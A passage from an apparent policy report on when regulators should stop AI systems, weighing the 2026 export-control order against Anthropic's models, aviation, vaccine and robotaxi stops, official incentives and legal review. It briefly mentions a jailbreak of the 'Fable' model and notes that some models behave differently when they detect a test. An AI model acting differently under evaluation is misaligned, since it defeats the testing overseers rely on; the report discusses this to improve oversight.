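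Legion mainly argued that the government lacked the power to issue the order. It claimed that the order exceeded the export-control statute and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. The court could have accepted these claims without deciding how dangerous the jailbreak was, and if it had rejected them, it might never have considered the danger.

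The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the company then dropped the case. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". If Legion had continued the suit, the government could have argued that the case was moot.

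Anthropic did not join the suit, and told The Next Web it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. The company had the most to gain from a ruling, but it also had federal contracts and a planned share listing to protect, and it wanted its models back within days. A developer in that position will usually negotiate rather than sue, leaving customers who know much less about the evidence to bring the cases.

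### Licensing without a statute

The order also affected models it did not cover. An official told Axios that developers would have to take any model at or above the level of Mythos to the administration. On 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for vetting powerful models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is now voluntary only in name, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely only after the government approved.

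The administration reportedly completed the scheme's rules in August but did not publish them. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the rules covered or whether developers could share those models with other governments.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank usually critical of the Trump administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the executive a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. Officials would have to disclose each restriction, and affected companies could challenge it in court under whichever statute it was issued. The export-control exemption would therefore no longer prevent a court challenge to an order like Lutnick's.

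## Can anyone tell afterwards whether a stop was needed?

To judge a stop by its outcome, a reviewer has to establish what would have happened without it. This is often impossible because the stop prevents the events that would have shown whether the system was dangerous. If a regulator withdraws a model that criminals would have used to attack a hospital, the attack doesn't happen, and the result looks the same as if the model had been harmless. But the developer can add up its lost sales, and its customers can describe the work they couldn't do. A reviewer who counts only visible results will therefore see nearly all the drawbacks of stops and few of their benefits.

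Investigators can sometimes recover the missing evidence. They can test the system in isolation, look for a physical cause, compare places that stopped with places that didn't, or let the activity resume and watch it closely. These methods are better at showing that a danger existed than at showing that it would have hurt anyone. A car with faulty brakes is dangerous even if its owner wasn't going to drive it that week. Proof that a model was or wasn't dangerous may be enough to decide whether to compensate its developer, but it doesn't settle whether the stop was needed.

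### A design fault in the Boeing 737 MAX

Until it grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maintained that it had no data showing the aircraft was unsafe, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. In its grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the FAA claimed little more than that new evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking suggested similarities between the two crashes, which raised "the possibility of a shared cause".

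Engineers later established that cause. According to the FAA's summary of the review (2020), the flight-control software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, the software pushed the aircraft's nose down. When the pilots used a switch to correct this and then released it, the software waited five seconds and pushed again. After several pushes, the pilots could no longer raise the nose with the ordinary controls.

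The review took more than 60,000 hours of FAA staff time and used over 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests. It uncovered a very rare computer failure that pilots would have had to correct quickly. The grounding therefore exposed a danger that nobody had mentioned when ordering it.

All this shows that the aircraft was dangerous, but not how many more would have crashed without the grounding. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required the repair on existing American aircraft before they could fly again, so nobody will observe how the old design would have performed. Comparing countries doesn't help either, because China grounded its fleet only two days before the United States did, which is far too short a time to reveal a difference in crash rates.

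A reviewer can still make a rough estimate. The House Transportation Committee found that in December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA had predicted what would happen if Boeing never fixed the software. It expected more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If all of them flew for the full period, the yearly rate per aircraft would be:

15 / (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.0001

The fleet had 387 aircraft at the time of the second crash. Over the 20 months of the grounding, they would have flown for 645 aircraft-years, with about a 7 per cent chance of another crash. On that estimate, the grounding was probably not needed.

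The actual record was far worse. From the first crash to the second, an average of about 310 aircraft flew for 132 days, which is one crash in roughly 110 aircraft-years. At that rate, the unrepaired fleet would have had almost six more crashes if it had kept flying during the grounding period. A single crash is weak evidence for a rate, but the FAA's prediction was almost certainly too low. The agency had assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly to the fault, but one of Boeing's test pilots had failed to respond in time in a simulator. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about that test.

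The result of the FAA's earlier decision to let the fleet fly is known. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, and the second crash killed 157 people. The FAA had expected a software fix by July 2019, and by its own figures the chance of a crash before then was only about 2 per cent. Whether the decision was a missed stop depends on whether the FAA's analysts should have distrusted those figures.

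### Counting cases after a vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Marks and Schuchat, 2021) reported six cases of a rare blood clot in the brain among more than 6.8 million doses, all in women aged 18 to 48.

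Officials could calculate a rate of clotting cases because millions of people had received the same vaccine. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, report 15 confirmed cases in 7.98 million doses by 21 April. Women under 50 had 7 cases per million doses, and older women had 0.9. Modelling suggested that resuming vaccination for six months would prevent 586 to 1,435 Covid deaths and lead to about 26 clotting cases. On 23 April the CDC's advisory committee voted 10 to 4 to resume, with a warning about the clots.

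The CDC could then watch what happened when vaccination with the same vaccine resumed. In *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022) counted 54 cases and eight deaths in 14.1 million doses by the end of August. Fifteen of these patients, three of whom died, had received the vaccine after the pause. The other 39 had received it before, although officials knew of only six cases when they ordered the pause. Seventeen of the 54 patients were men, so the danger was also less confined to women than it had seemed.

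Clinics had given about 6.8 million doses in six weeks, so the ten-day pause held back roughly 1.6 million. At the rates Oliver and colleagues found, those doses would have caused about six clotting cases and one death. The pause was therefore probably needed, in the sense that some people would have been seriously hurt without it.

The pause may still have done more harm than good. In the CDC's model, 1.6 million doses would have prevented roughly 100 to 240 Covid deaths over six months. If most people who missed a dose soon got another vaccine, the pause only delayed much of that benefit, but if many of them never got vaccinated, it led to far more deaths than it prevented. MacNeil and colleagues report that the share of people willing to take this vaccine fell from 49 to 19 per cent, but polls gave mixed results on vaccination in general. In one, 40 per cent of people said they were more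 likely to get vaccinated than a month earlier, while in another, about half of unvaccinated people said they were less likely to.

The pause also gave officials time to warn doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, a common treatment for other clots. That warning should have saved lives, but the death rate among patients didn't fall. Five of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause died, compared with three of the 15 vaccinated after it. There were too few patients to show that the warning was useless. Oliver and colleagues think the worst clots progressed too fast for treatment.

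In December 2021 the advisory committee unanimously recommended other vaccines over this one. That doesn't show it was wrong to resume in April, because vaccines were scarce then. By December, Americans could easily get an alternative that worked better and had less serious side effects.

### A rare fault in Cruise's taxis

Investigators also found the cause of the accident that led California to suspend Cruise's permits, but this accident was much rarer. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles an hour, according to the suspension order from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023).

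Cruise spent three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it moved the car out of traffic instead of keeping it still. Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By 2 November, Cruise had an update that would have kept the car still.

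The department had suspended the permits on 24 October, nine days before Cruise reported the update. If Cruise's driverless cars had driven 300,000 miles in those nine days, the chance of another such collision would have been between 0.3 and 3 per cent, so the suspension probably didn't prevent one. But Cruise calculated the accident rate itself, while its permits were at stake, and the rate covers only the fault the company had found.

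The department also had a reason that no simulation could test. It said Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and hadn't told them that the taxi then moved again. The officials learned about the second movement from another agency. A regulator that can't trust a company's account of one accident has reason to worry about other faults, but a reviewer can only guess what else Cruise might have withheld and whom those faults might have hurt.

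The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date but let Cruise continue testing with safety drivers. If Cruise had later brought back its driverless taxis, their record could have shown how well the repair worked. But Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, as KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* reports. The suspension may have contributed to that decision, but Cruise was already losing money, so a reviewer couldn't attribute the whole loss to the suspension.

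### Could anyone have stopped the AI systems that did harm?

Perez started instead with reported AI harms and considered whether anyone could have stopped the system. Nobody did in 972 incidents, about 80 per cent of the total. Two language models classified 340 of these as cases where a means of stopping the system was available but unused, and the other 632 as cases where a stop was possible in principle but the necessary law or technology was missing. They didn't class any incident as impossible to stop even in principle.

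In 506 of the 632 cases, the missing element was legal or institutional. American courts, for example, kept using COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, for years after researchers documented its errors, and no institution was set up to withdraw it. In the other 126, the technology was missing. A security robot that ran into a child at a shopping mall in 2016 would have needed better hazard detection than existed at the time. Technology was the missing element in 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that acted with little human supervision.

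These classifications are uncertain. The two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents. They agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only about 60 per cent. They had the same information for both judgments, so the difference suggests that it is harder to judge what could have happened than what did. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder or more serious cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five. The share of legal gaps is large partly because of a decision to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, even though no one can reliably screen them out in advance.

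The database also can't show how often stops succeed, because people rarely report disasters that were prevented. Suppose 1,000 AI systems are about to cause harm, and their operators stop 900 in time. If the database includes all 100 failures but only 25 of the successes, it will contain 125 incidents, and 80 per cent of them will show no stop. That is about the proportion Perez found, but in this example the true figure is 10 per cent. Perez acknowledges that successful stops are less likely to be reported, and nobody knows how many there are.

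### What twenty unneeded stops prove

Even perfect knowledge of each outcome wouldn't make it easy to judge an oversight body on its record. Suppose a body says that each of its stops answers a 10 per cent risk of serious harm, and a reviewer later learns for certain which stops were needed. After 20 stops, the chance that none was needed is:

If the risk was 10 per cent, as the body said: 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent

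If the risk was really 2 per cent: 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67 per cent

Twenty unneeded stops should make the reviewer suspicious, because that record is about five and a half times as likely if the body exaggerates the risk fivefold as if it judges the risk correctly. A reviewer who had thought the two explanations equally likely would now put the chance that the true risk was 2 per cent at about 85 per cent. But a rule that dismissed officials after 20 unneeded stops in a row would also dismiss 12 per cent of those who had judged the risk correctly. It would also miss a third of the bodies that exaggerated, because at least one of their 20 stops would have been needed.

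The Brier score, which measures the gap between forecasts and results, wouldn't expose the exaggeration. If a body made 20 forecasts of a 10 per cent risk of harm and the harm never occurred, it would score 0.01, very close to the perfect score of 0. It would get that score whether the true risk was 10 per cent or 2 per cent.

A longer record would help. Out of 100 stops, an average of ten would be needed if the body was right about the 10 per cent risk, and two if the true risk was 2 per cent. If the reviewer treated five or fewer needed stops as a sign of exaggeration, they would wrongly accuse about 6 per cent of accurate bodies and miss about 2 per cent of exaggerating ones. But a body that orders four stops a year would take 25 years to reach 100, and the technology would be very different by then.

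The calculation also assumes that the stops are independent. If the body used the same faulty test to justify all 20, they might all repeat one mistake, and the reviewer would learn more by examining the test than by counting the stops.

Exaggerating a risk also does not always lead to a bad decision. If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the stop, a stop is worth ordering at any risk above 1 per cent, so the body would have been right to act whether the risk was 2 or 10 per cent. If the harm would be only 20 times as bad, the threshold is 5 per cent, and exaggerating the risk from 2 to 10 per cent would have led to 20 unwarranted stops.

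### Rare catastrophes

Stops meant to prevent rare catastrophes are the hardest to judge by their results, because a stop can be warranted even when the chance of harm is tiny. The table shows the probability that none of a body's stops was needed.

| Number of stops | 10 per cent risk each time | 2 per cent risk | 0.1 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 59 per cent | 90 per cent | 99.5 per cent |
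| **20** | 12 per cent | 67 per cent | 98 per cent |
| **100** | Under 0.01 per cent | 13 per cent | 90 per cent |

Suppose a disaster would do 2,000 times as much harm as a stop, so that a stop is justified when the risk of disaster is above 0.05 per cent. If a body orders 20 stops, each at a true risk of 0.1 per cent, every stop is justified, but there is a 98 per cent chance that none of them prevented a disaster. If the true risk were only 0.01 per cent, no stop would be justified, and the chance that none prevented a disaster would be almost the same, at 99.8 per cent. At a true risk of 0.1 per cent, it would take about 3,000 stops to have a 95 per cent chance that at least one was needed. Letting some of the systems run for comparison would provide evidence sooner, but it would risk the disaster.

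The vaccine was easier to assess because each dose put only one person at risk, so a few cases among millions of doses revealed the rate. An AI developer could similarly count harmful answers per million conversations, but it couldn't use this method for disasters that might happen only once.

A reviewer can do better by dividing the forecast into parts and checking the parts that are testable. Suppose a regulator withdraws a model because it sees a 50 per cent chance that the model can attack a power grid, a 20 per cent chance that someone would then use it to try, and a 1 per cent chance that the attempt would succeed:

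0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

After a stop, testers can examine whether the model has the ability that prompted it, much as later tests of Fable 5 examined what its jailbreak added. Suppose the regulator gave each of 20 models a 50 per cent chance of having the ability, and none had it. That would be strong evidence that the regulator's estimates were too high, because accurate estimates would produce such a result only about once in a million times. A reviewer who only counted averted disasters would learn almost nothing from the same 20 stops.

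Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it, but proving that a model lacks an ability is harder. They may not have found the right method, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Testers also need the version that the regulator stopped, because they can't establish how dangerous it was by testing a repaired one. No test of the model can establish whether someone would have attacked the grid or whether the grid's defences would have held. For those parts of the forecast, the reviewer has to examine the evidence the regulator had when it acted.

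## Does judging by outcome deter stops that were warranted?

If reviewers often can't tell whether a stop was needed, officials may expect criticism for almost every stop they order. They may then let a system run even when the evidence justifies stopping it. Courts protect company directors partly because directors who feared liability would avoid worthwhile risks. The argument is less straightforward for shutdowns, because officials can also expect blame if they do nothing and a disaster follows.

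### A model of the official's choice

Suppose that stopping an AI system would cost the public $1 billion, and that the disaster the system might cause would cost $100 billion. Stopping it is worthwhile if the risk of disaster is above 1 per cent.

The official who decides doesn't pay either sum, but may lose reputation, a promotion or a job. Suppose this personal loss is 10 units if they let the system run and a disaster follows, and 1 unit if they stop it and nothing ever proves them right. Suppose also that later evidence publicly vindicates one in five needed stops and none of the unneeded ones.

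If the risk of disaster is p, letting the system run costs the official 10p units on average. Stopping it costs 1 unit unless later evidence vindicates the stop, which has a probability of 0.2p. An official who considers only their own interests will therefore stop the system if:

10p > 1 − 0.2p, or p > 1 / 10.2 ≈ 9.8 per cent

When the risk is between 1 and 9.8 per cent, a stop is warranted but the official does better by not ordering it. At a risk of 5 per cent, for example, the official exposes the public to an expected loss of $5 billion to save $1 billion.

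The table shows how the threshold moves if one of these assumptions changes.

| Assumption | Risk above which the official stops the system |
|---|---|
| **Original figures** | 9.8 per cent |
| **Later evidence vindicates every needed stop** | 9.1 per cent |
| **The official has a 50 per cent chance of leaving before a disaster and escaping blame** | 19 per cent |
| **A disaster costs the official 100 units** | 1 per cent |
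| **An unvindicated but soundly made stop costs the official 0.1 units** | 1 per cent |
| **An unvindicated stop costs the official nothing** | Any risk at all |

Better evidence afterwards would help very little, because most stops ordered at a 5 or 10 per cent risk aren't needed, and testing can't show that they were. The main problem is that a disaster is 100 times as bad as a stop for the public, but the official's penalty for it is only ten times as large.

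Reducing the penalty for a soundly made stop corrects that ratio:

10p > 0.1 × (1 − 0.2p), or p > 0.1 / 10.02 ≈ 1 per cent

With no penalty at all, the official would gain by stopping a system that had a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, even though the stop would cost $1 billion and avoid an expected loss of only $100,000. The lower penalty should therefore apply only if the evidence justified the stop, and a reviewer can't establish that from the result alone.

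Most officials also care about the public. If this one minds a public loss of $10 billion as much as a personal loss of 1 unit, their threshold falls from 9.8 to about 5.4 per cent, which is still far above 1 per cent. How well the model describes real officials depends on how harshly people judge both inaction before a disaster and stops that seem unneeded.

### How people judge a decision once they know the result

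Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision worse because it turned out badly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for it by describing medical decisions to 20 students. In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. The students rated his physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that it failed.

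The students knew the odds the physician had faced, so the result should have made no difference. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them whether the result ought to count. Seven said no, but had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

That experiment was small, and each student saw both versions of every case. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a wider gap than in the original. Unlike the students, most participants thought results should count, but the 44 who disagreed also rated the decision higher after a success.

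Stopping an AI system is more like turning down a gamble than choosing an operation. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 40 students rated people's choices between two prizes on a scale from −30 to 30. One man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of winning $300, and he learned how the gamble turned out either way.

| | The gamble wins | The gamble loses |
|---|---|---|
| **He takes the gamble** | 7.5 | −6.5 |
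| **He takes the $200** | 9.3 | 15.1 |

The man who took the $200 was rated lower if the gamble would have won. A regulator faces the same problem if a model it withdrew later passes every test. But even when the gamble would have won, the man was rated slightly higher for taking the $200 than for gambling and winning, although the gamble was worth $240 on average. Across all the choices in the experiment, the result changed the rating by about 10 points for people who took the riskier option and about 5 for people who declined it.

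These students judged a failed gamble more harshly than unnecessary caution, which is evidence against the claim that outcome review mainly deters stops. But the man was choosing for himself, whereas other people bear the losses when an official stops a system out of caution.

*Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) reports an experiment in which one person chose between a lottery and a safe asset, and a second person received whatever the choice paid. The second person then divided some money between the chooser and a third party. Recipients held choosers responsible for the lottery's result even when the choosers had picked the safe asset. A developer's customers might similarly blame a regulator for withdrawing a model that turned out to be harmless.

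This kind of blame can be reasonable outside a laboratory. The University of Melbourne's *Why Blame?*, a summary of the experiment, explains that a risky venture that pays off was probably more promising than it first appeared, so an adviser who rejected it may not have looked carefully enough. Similarly, a model's clean results after a stop are some evidence that the regulator misread the earlier results.

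Baron and Hershey also accept that results are useful evidence when the reviewer knows much less than the decision-maker, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. The result may matter a great deal to a reviewer who suspects that a department has left an embarrassing test out of the file, though it adds little when the file is complete. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, courts decide what to do with such evidence "in a scattershot fashion".

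### Hindsight after a disaster

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once an event has happened, that it was more predictable than it was. After a disaster, this bias leads people to judge the official who did not stop the system more harshly.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, told 76 Stanford students about a city with a new drawbridge. Debris caught under the bridge in winter could cause a flood costing $1 million. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to raise the bridge in time, which was worthwhile if the yearly risk of a flood was above 10 per cent.

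Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before anything had happened, and only six out of 25 (24 per cent) would have hired an operator. The others heard nearly identical evidence at a trial, after the city had decided not to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only what the city had known when it decided, but 29 out of 51 (57 per cent) still found the city liable.

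The judge also warned about half of the trial group that hindsight is always "20/20" and asked them to imagine how events could have gone differently. The warning made almost no difference. Fourteen of the 25 students who heard it found the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 who didn't hear it. A court or inquiry therefore can't rely on a simple reminder to keep its judgment fair.

A stop is a precaution, like hiring the operator, so this bias gives officials a reason to order more stops. Kamin and Rachlinski predicted that people who expect such judgments will spend more on safety than it is worth. But in the earlier model, an official starts out too reluctant to stop. If hindsight raised the penalty for a disaster from 10 units to 20, the threshold for stopping would fall from 9.8 to about 5 per cent, closer to the correct 1 per cent. Hindsight bias can therefore be unfair to one official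 and still improve the decisions of others. Protecting officials from hindsight only after disasters would make missed stops more likely.

The drawbridge experiment doesn't show which mistake people condemn more, because none of the students judged a city that had paid an operator for years without a flood. The students also decided alone, whereas jurors deliberate. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that a trial may encourage blame in a way a planning hearing doesn't, though the students given the trial version also estimated the risk as higher.

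### Officials who avoid complaints

Unlike students in an experiment, officials have careers to protect. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast 2003) considers officials whose superiors learn of mistakes mainly from complaints. These officials have a reason to grant requests they should refuse. If a regulator withdraws a developer's model, the developer will complain within hours, but the people the model endangers may not know they have anything to complain about.

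Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, developed a similar theory and tested it on regulators. In this theory, officials want to serve the public but also want future employers and colleagues to think them competent. A company they regulate will publicise their mistakes if they are tough on it but keep quiet if they are generous. Able officials can risk being tough because they expect to be right. Less able ones are sometimes generous just to avoid scrutiny. If AI regulators behave the same way, those who are least sure how to interpret a test result will be the most reluctant to act on it.

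Leaver tested the theory with data from 1982 to 1990 on 99 electricity companies in 39 American states, where state commissions regulated prices. When a company's costs fell, the commission could open a review to lower its prices, and the company would object. Leaver expected commissioners with short terms to avoid these disputes because they would soon need another job. The data fitted this prediction. Where costs had fallen most sharply, the chance of a review in a given year was about 12 percentage points higher with a six-year term than with a five-year term. Where costs had risen most, term length made no difference. Each extra year of term was also associated with a saving of about $20 a year for the average household.

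This is good, though indirect, evidence that fear of criticism can make regulators lenient. Leaver inferred the commissioners' fears from the length of their terms, and the records didn't consistently show whether the commission or the company had started a review. A commission that allows high electricity prices also has less to fear from being lenient than a regulator that allows an AI disaster, because it will rarely face a public inquiry into hundreds of deaths.

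Officials admit to making decisions to protect themselves. In *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year had a "defensive component", meaning that the manager had passed over the option that was best for the organisation in order to avoid personal consequences. The average was 2.5. Eighty per cent of managers reported at least one such decision, and 17 per cent said that at least half of theirs were defensive.

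These decisions were more common in teams that responded to failure by looking for someone to blame. A survey can't prove that blame caused them, but *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports related evidence from an experiment with 315 managers. They made more defensive decisions in scenarios where people felt unsafe admitting mistakes and their leader lacked authenticity. Neither study shows that blame leads to fewer shutdowns, because an official who fears blame might also shut down a harmless system as a precaution.

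### Personal liability in Italy

The Court of Auditors can make Italian officials repay losses they cause to public funds, which is a more direct threat than criticism. *Indagine sull'amministrazione difensiva* (Decarolis, 2020) surveyed 538 officials who manage public contracts. The officials estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of decisions, their own and those of their organisations, were defensive. Many had bought insurance against liability for such losses. *Defensive Administration*, by Battini and Decarolis, looked for evidence beyond officials' own accounts. It used data on this insurance to show that defensive behaviour exists, and compared the court's activity with the timing of public works tenders to estimate its effects.

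In 2020 Italy temporarily limited officials' liability to harm they had caused intentionally. But officials remained liable for gross negligence when the harm came from a failure to act. An official who feared being sued therefore had a reason to sign a contract rather than delay it. The same rule for AI would protect a regulator who stopped a system but not one who ignored a warning.

The shield resembles the model's lower penalty for stops, but it also protected grossly negligent officials. Foà (2025), in *Oltre lo “scudo erariale”*, notes that Italy extended it repeatedly and asks whether weaker deterrence is the only way to make public administration more capable. The reform that took effect in January 2026 is more selective. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it defines gross negligence and excludes from it decisions based on prevailing case law or the opinion of a competent authority.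 An AI regulator with similar protection could safely order a stop that its official testing body had recommended, but would risk personal liability for a stop based on an invented danger.

This evidence is most relevant to proposals that would make officials pay for unneeded stops. American officials already have broad immunity from such claims, so they have more reason to worry about their careers than about having to pay.

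### Drug regulators and the opposite mistake

The FDA is the best-known example of a regulator with an incentive to be too cautious. In 1974 its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a new drug, while hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count. Doctors can identify many of the victims when the FDA approves a harmful drug, but nobody can easily say which patients would have lived if it had approved a good one sooner.

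If officials fear disasters more than delays, judging them by results will produce too many restrictions, the opposite of what the deterrence argument predicts. But the FDA's record is mixed. A drug trial normally has to meet a standard that a useless drug would pass by luck at most 2.5 per cent of the time. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated what this figure should be if regulators weighed the harm from approving useless drugs against the harm from rejecting good ones. They put it at roughly 24 to 28 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had few treatments, so the usual standard was far too cautious. For prostate cancer the figure was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, which made the usual standard slightly too lax.

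Refusing to approve a new drug also differs from withdrawing one that people already take. In November 2000 Glaxo Wellcome withdrew Lotronex, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, after reports of severe complications and deaths. Patients who had relied on it campaigned for its return, and in 2002 the FDA allowed it back with restrictions. A drug that has never been on sale has no comparable group, because few patients know it would have helped them.

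An oversight body that vets AI models before release is therefore more likely to make the FDA's mistake and hold back safe ones. A body deciding whether to recall a model that millions of people already use faces strong pressure not to act. Outcome review is more likely to deter a recall than a refusal to release, even if the danger is the same.

Officials have ordered drastic stops on thin evidence, including those on Chilean fruit, the Covid vaccine and deepwater drilling. But each followed an alarming event that made doing nothing look dangerous. Even such an event isn't always enough, since regulators did not ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash. An official whose only evidence is a worrying test result that few people have seen has much less to fear from doing nothing. These stops therefore don't rule out deterrence in the cases where it would do the most damage.

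### Courts rarely review a failure to stop

American law also treats the two mistakes differently. In *Heckler v Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death in Oklahoma and Texas asked the FDA to stop the states from using lethal injection drugs that the agency had never approved as safe and effective for executions. The FDA refused, and the prisoners sued.

The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Justice William Rehnquist explained that an agency has limited staff and, like a prosecutor, must choose which violations to pursue. An agency that declines to act doesn't use its power to coerce anyone, and a refusal gives a court less to examine than an order would.

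Rehnquist's point about staff is persuasive when an agency has thousands of minor violations to choose from, but weaker when a regulator has tested one powerful AI model, found a serious danger and done nothing. Inaction can also do harm even when it coerces no one. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption, partly because a government's refusal to act can hurt people as badly as its orders can.

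A challenger can overcome the presumption if the statute tells the agency when it must act. The Court also left open whether a challenger could do so when an agency wrongly believes it has no power to act, or adopts a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties. Most shutdown powers would not help a challenger much. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would permit an order after an incident but not require one. Someone who feared the system would seldom be able to persuade a court to intervene, while the company could challenge any order it received.

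An official can therefore avoid judicial review by never ordering a stop. Suppose that, in the model, a court has a 30 per cent chance of cancelling each stop, which would cost the official another unit. The threshold would rise from 9.8 to about 12.7 per cent:

10p > 1 − 0.2p + 0.3, or p > 1.3 / 10.2 ≈ 12.7 per cent

Under process review, the official can reduce that 30 per cent by considering alternatives and explaining the order properly. But no amount of care can ensure that a warranted stop will turn out to have been needed. So the threat of a court case over the official's reasons should deter warranted stops less than the threat of blame for the result, as long as the official has time to prepare the order.

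### Making inaction easier to review

American car safety law partly fills this gap. Anyone can petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to start a defect proceeding. The agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons for any denial. However, in *Center for Auto Safety v Dole* (1988), a federal appeals court held that judges could not review such a denial.

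A similar duty for AI would be useful even without judicial review. If a testing body reported that a model could help someone design a pathogen, the regulator would have to decide within days whether to stop the model, and would have to record its reasons. Someone would have to take responsibility for letting the model run. If a disaster followed, an inquiry could compare the decision with the evidence the regulator had, instead of guessing what officials knew.

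Such a rule should also cover officials who avoid asking for evidence. Suppose an official would face a penalty of 10 units after a disaster if they had ignored a warning from a test, but only 3 if they had never received one. If the risk of disaster is 5 per cent, their expected penalty for letting the system run is 0.5 units with the warning and 0.15 without it. They may therefore prefer not to order the test. Delaware's *Caremark* duties address a similar problem in companies.

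European human rights law goes further than *Heckler*, at least after people have been hurt. In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, burying nearby homes and killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of this danger almost two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life because officials knew, or ought to have known, of the risk and had not done enough to protect residents.

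The explosion gave the survivors grounds for a case, but the court examined what warnings the authorities had received and what precautions they could have taken. It did not treat the deaths as proof that the authorities had decided badly. This is a good model for reviewing missed stops, though it only works if someone recorded the warning. It also does little for people exposed to a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet.

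### Whether blame after a disaster is enough

Officials who fail to prevent a disaster can be prosecuted as well as criticized. In April 2009 an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila, in central Italy. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison for manslaughter, because their reassurances before the earthquake had allegedly led some residents to stay indoors. An appeals court cleared the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence to two years. An Italian official who followed the case would have had a strong reason to issue a warning even when the evidence was weak.

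If officials expected such punishment after every disaster, it could outweigh the complaints they receive about unneeded stops. In the model, a penalty of 100 units for a disaster lowers the threshold to 1 per cent. But the people responsible often escape punishment. The disaster may come years after the decision, when the official has retired. Several bodies may have had the power to act, and each can say it was waiting for another. In Istanbul, Turkish courts gave two mayors small fines for neglecting their duties, then suspended the fines.

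Punishment also can't grow in proportion to the size of the disaster. Suppose the AI system could cause $10 trillion of damage instead of $100 billion. A stop costing $1 billion would then be worthwhile at any risk above 0.01 per cent. But an official can lose a job or go to prison only once, so the penalty might still be 10 units. In that case the official would still stop the system only if the risk was above 9.8 per cent, almost a thousand times the level that justifies a stop.

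Blame after disasters is therefore most likely to offset the deterrent to ordering a stop when the harm is moderate, appears quickly and has an obvious culprit. It is least adequate for rare catastrophes. Harsher punishment can't make up the shortfall there, so an oversight system has to reduce what officials lose by ordering a well-founded stop that is never vindicated.

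## Does process review catch bad decisions or only reward good paperwork?

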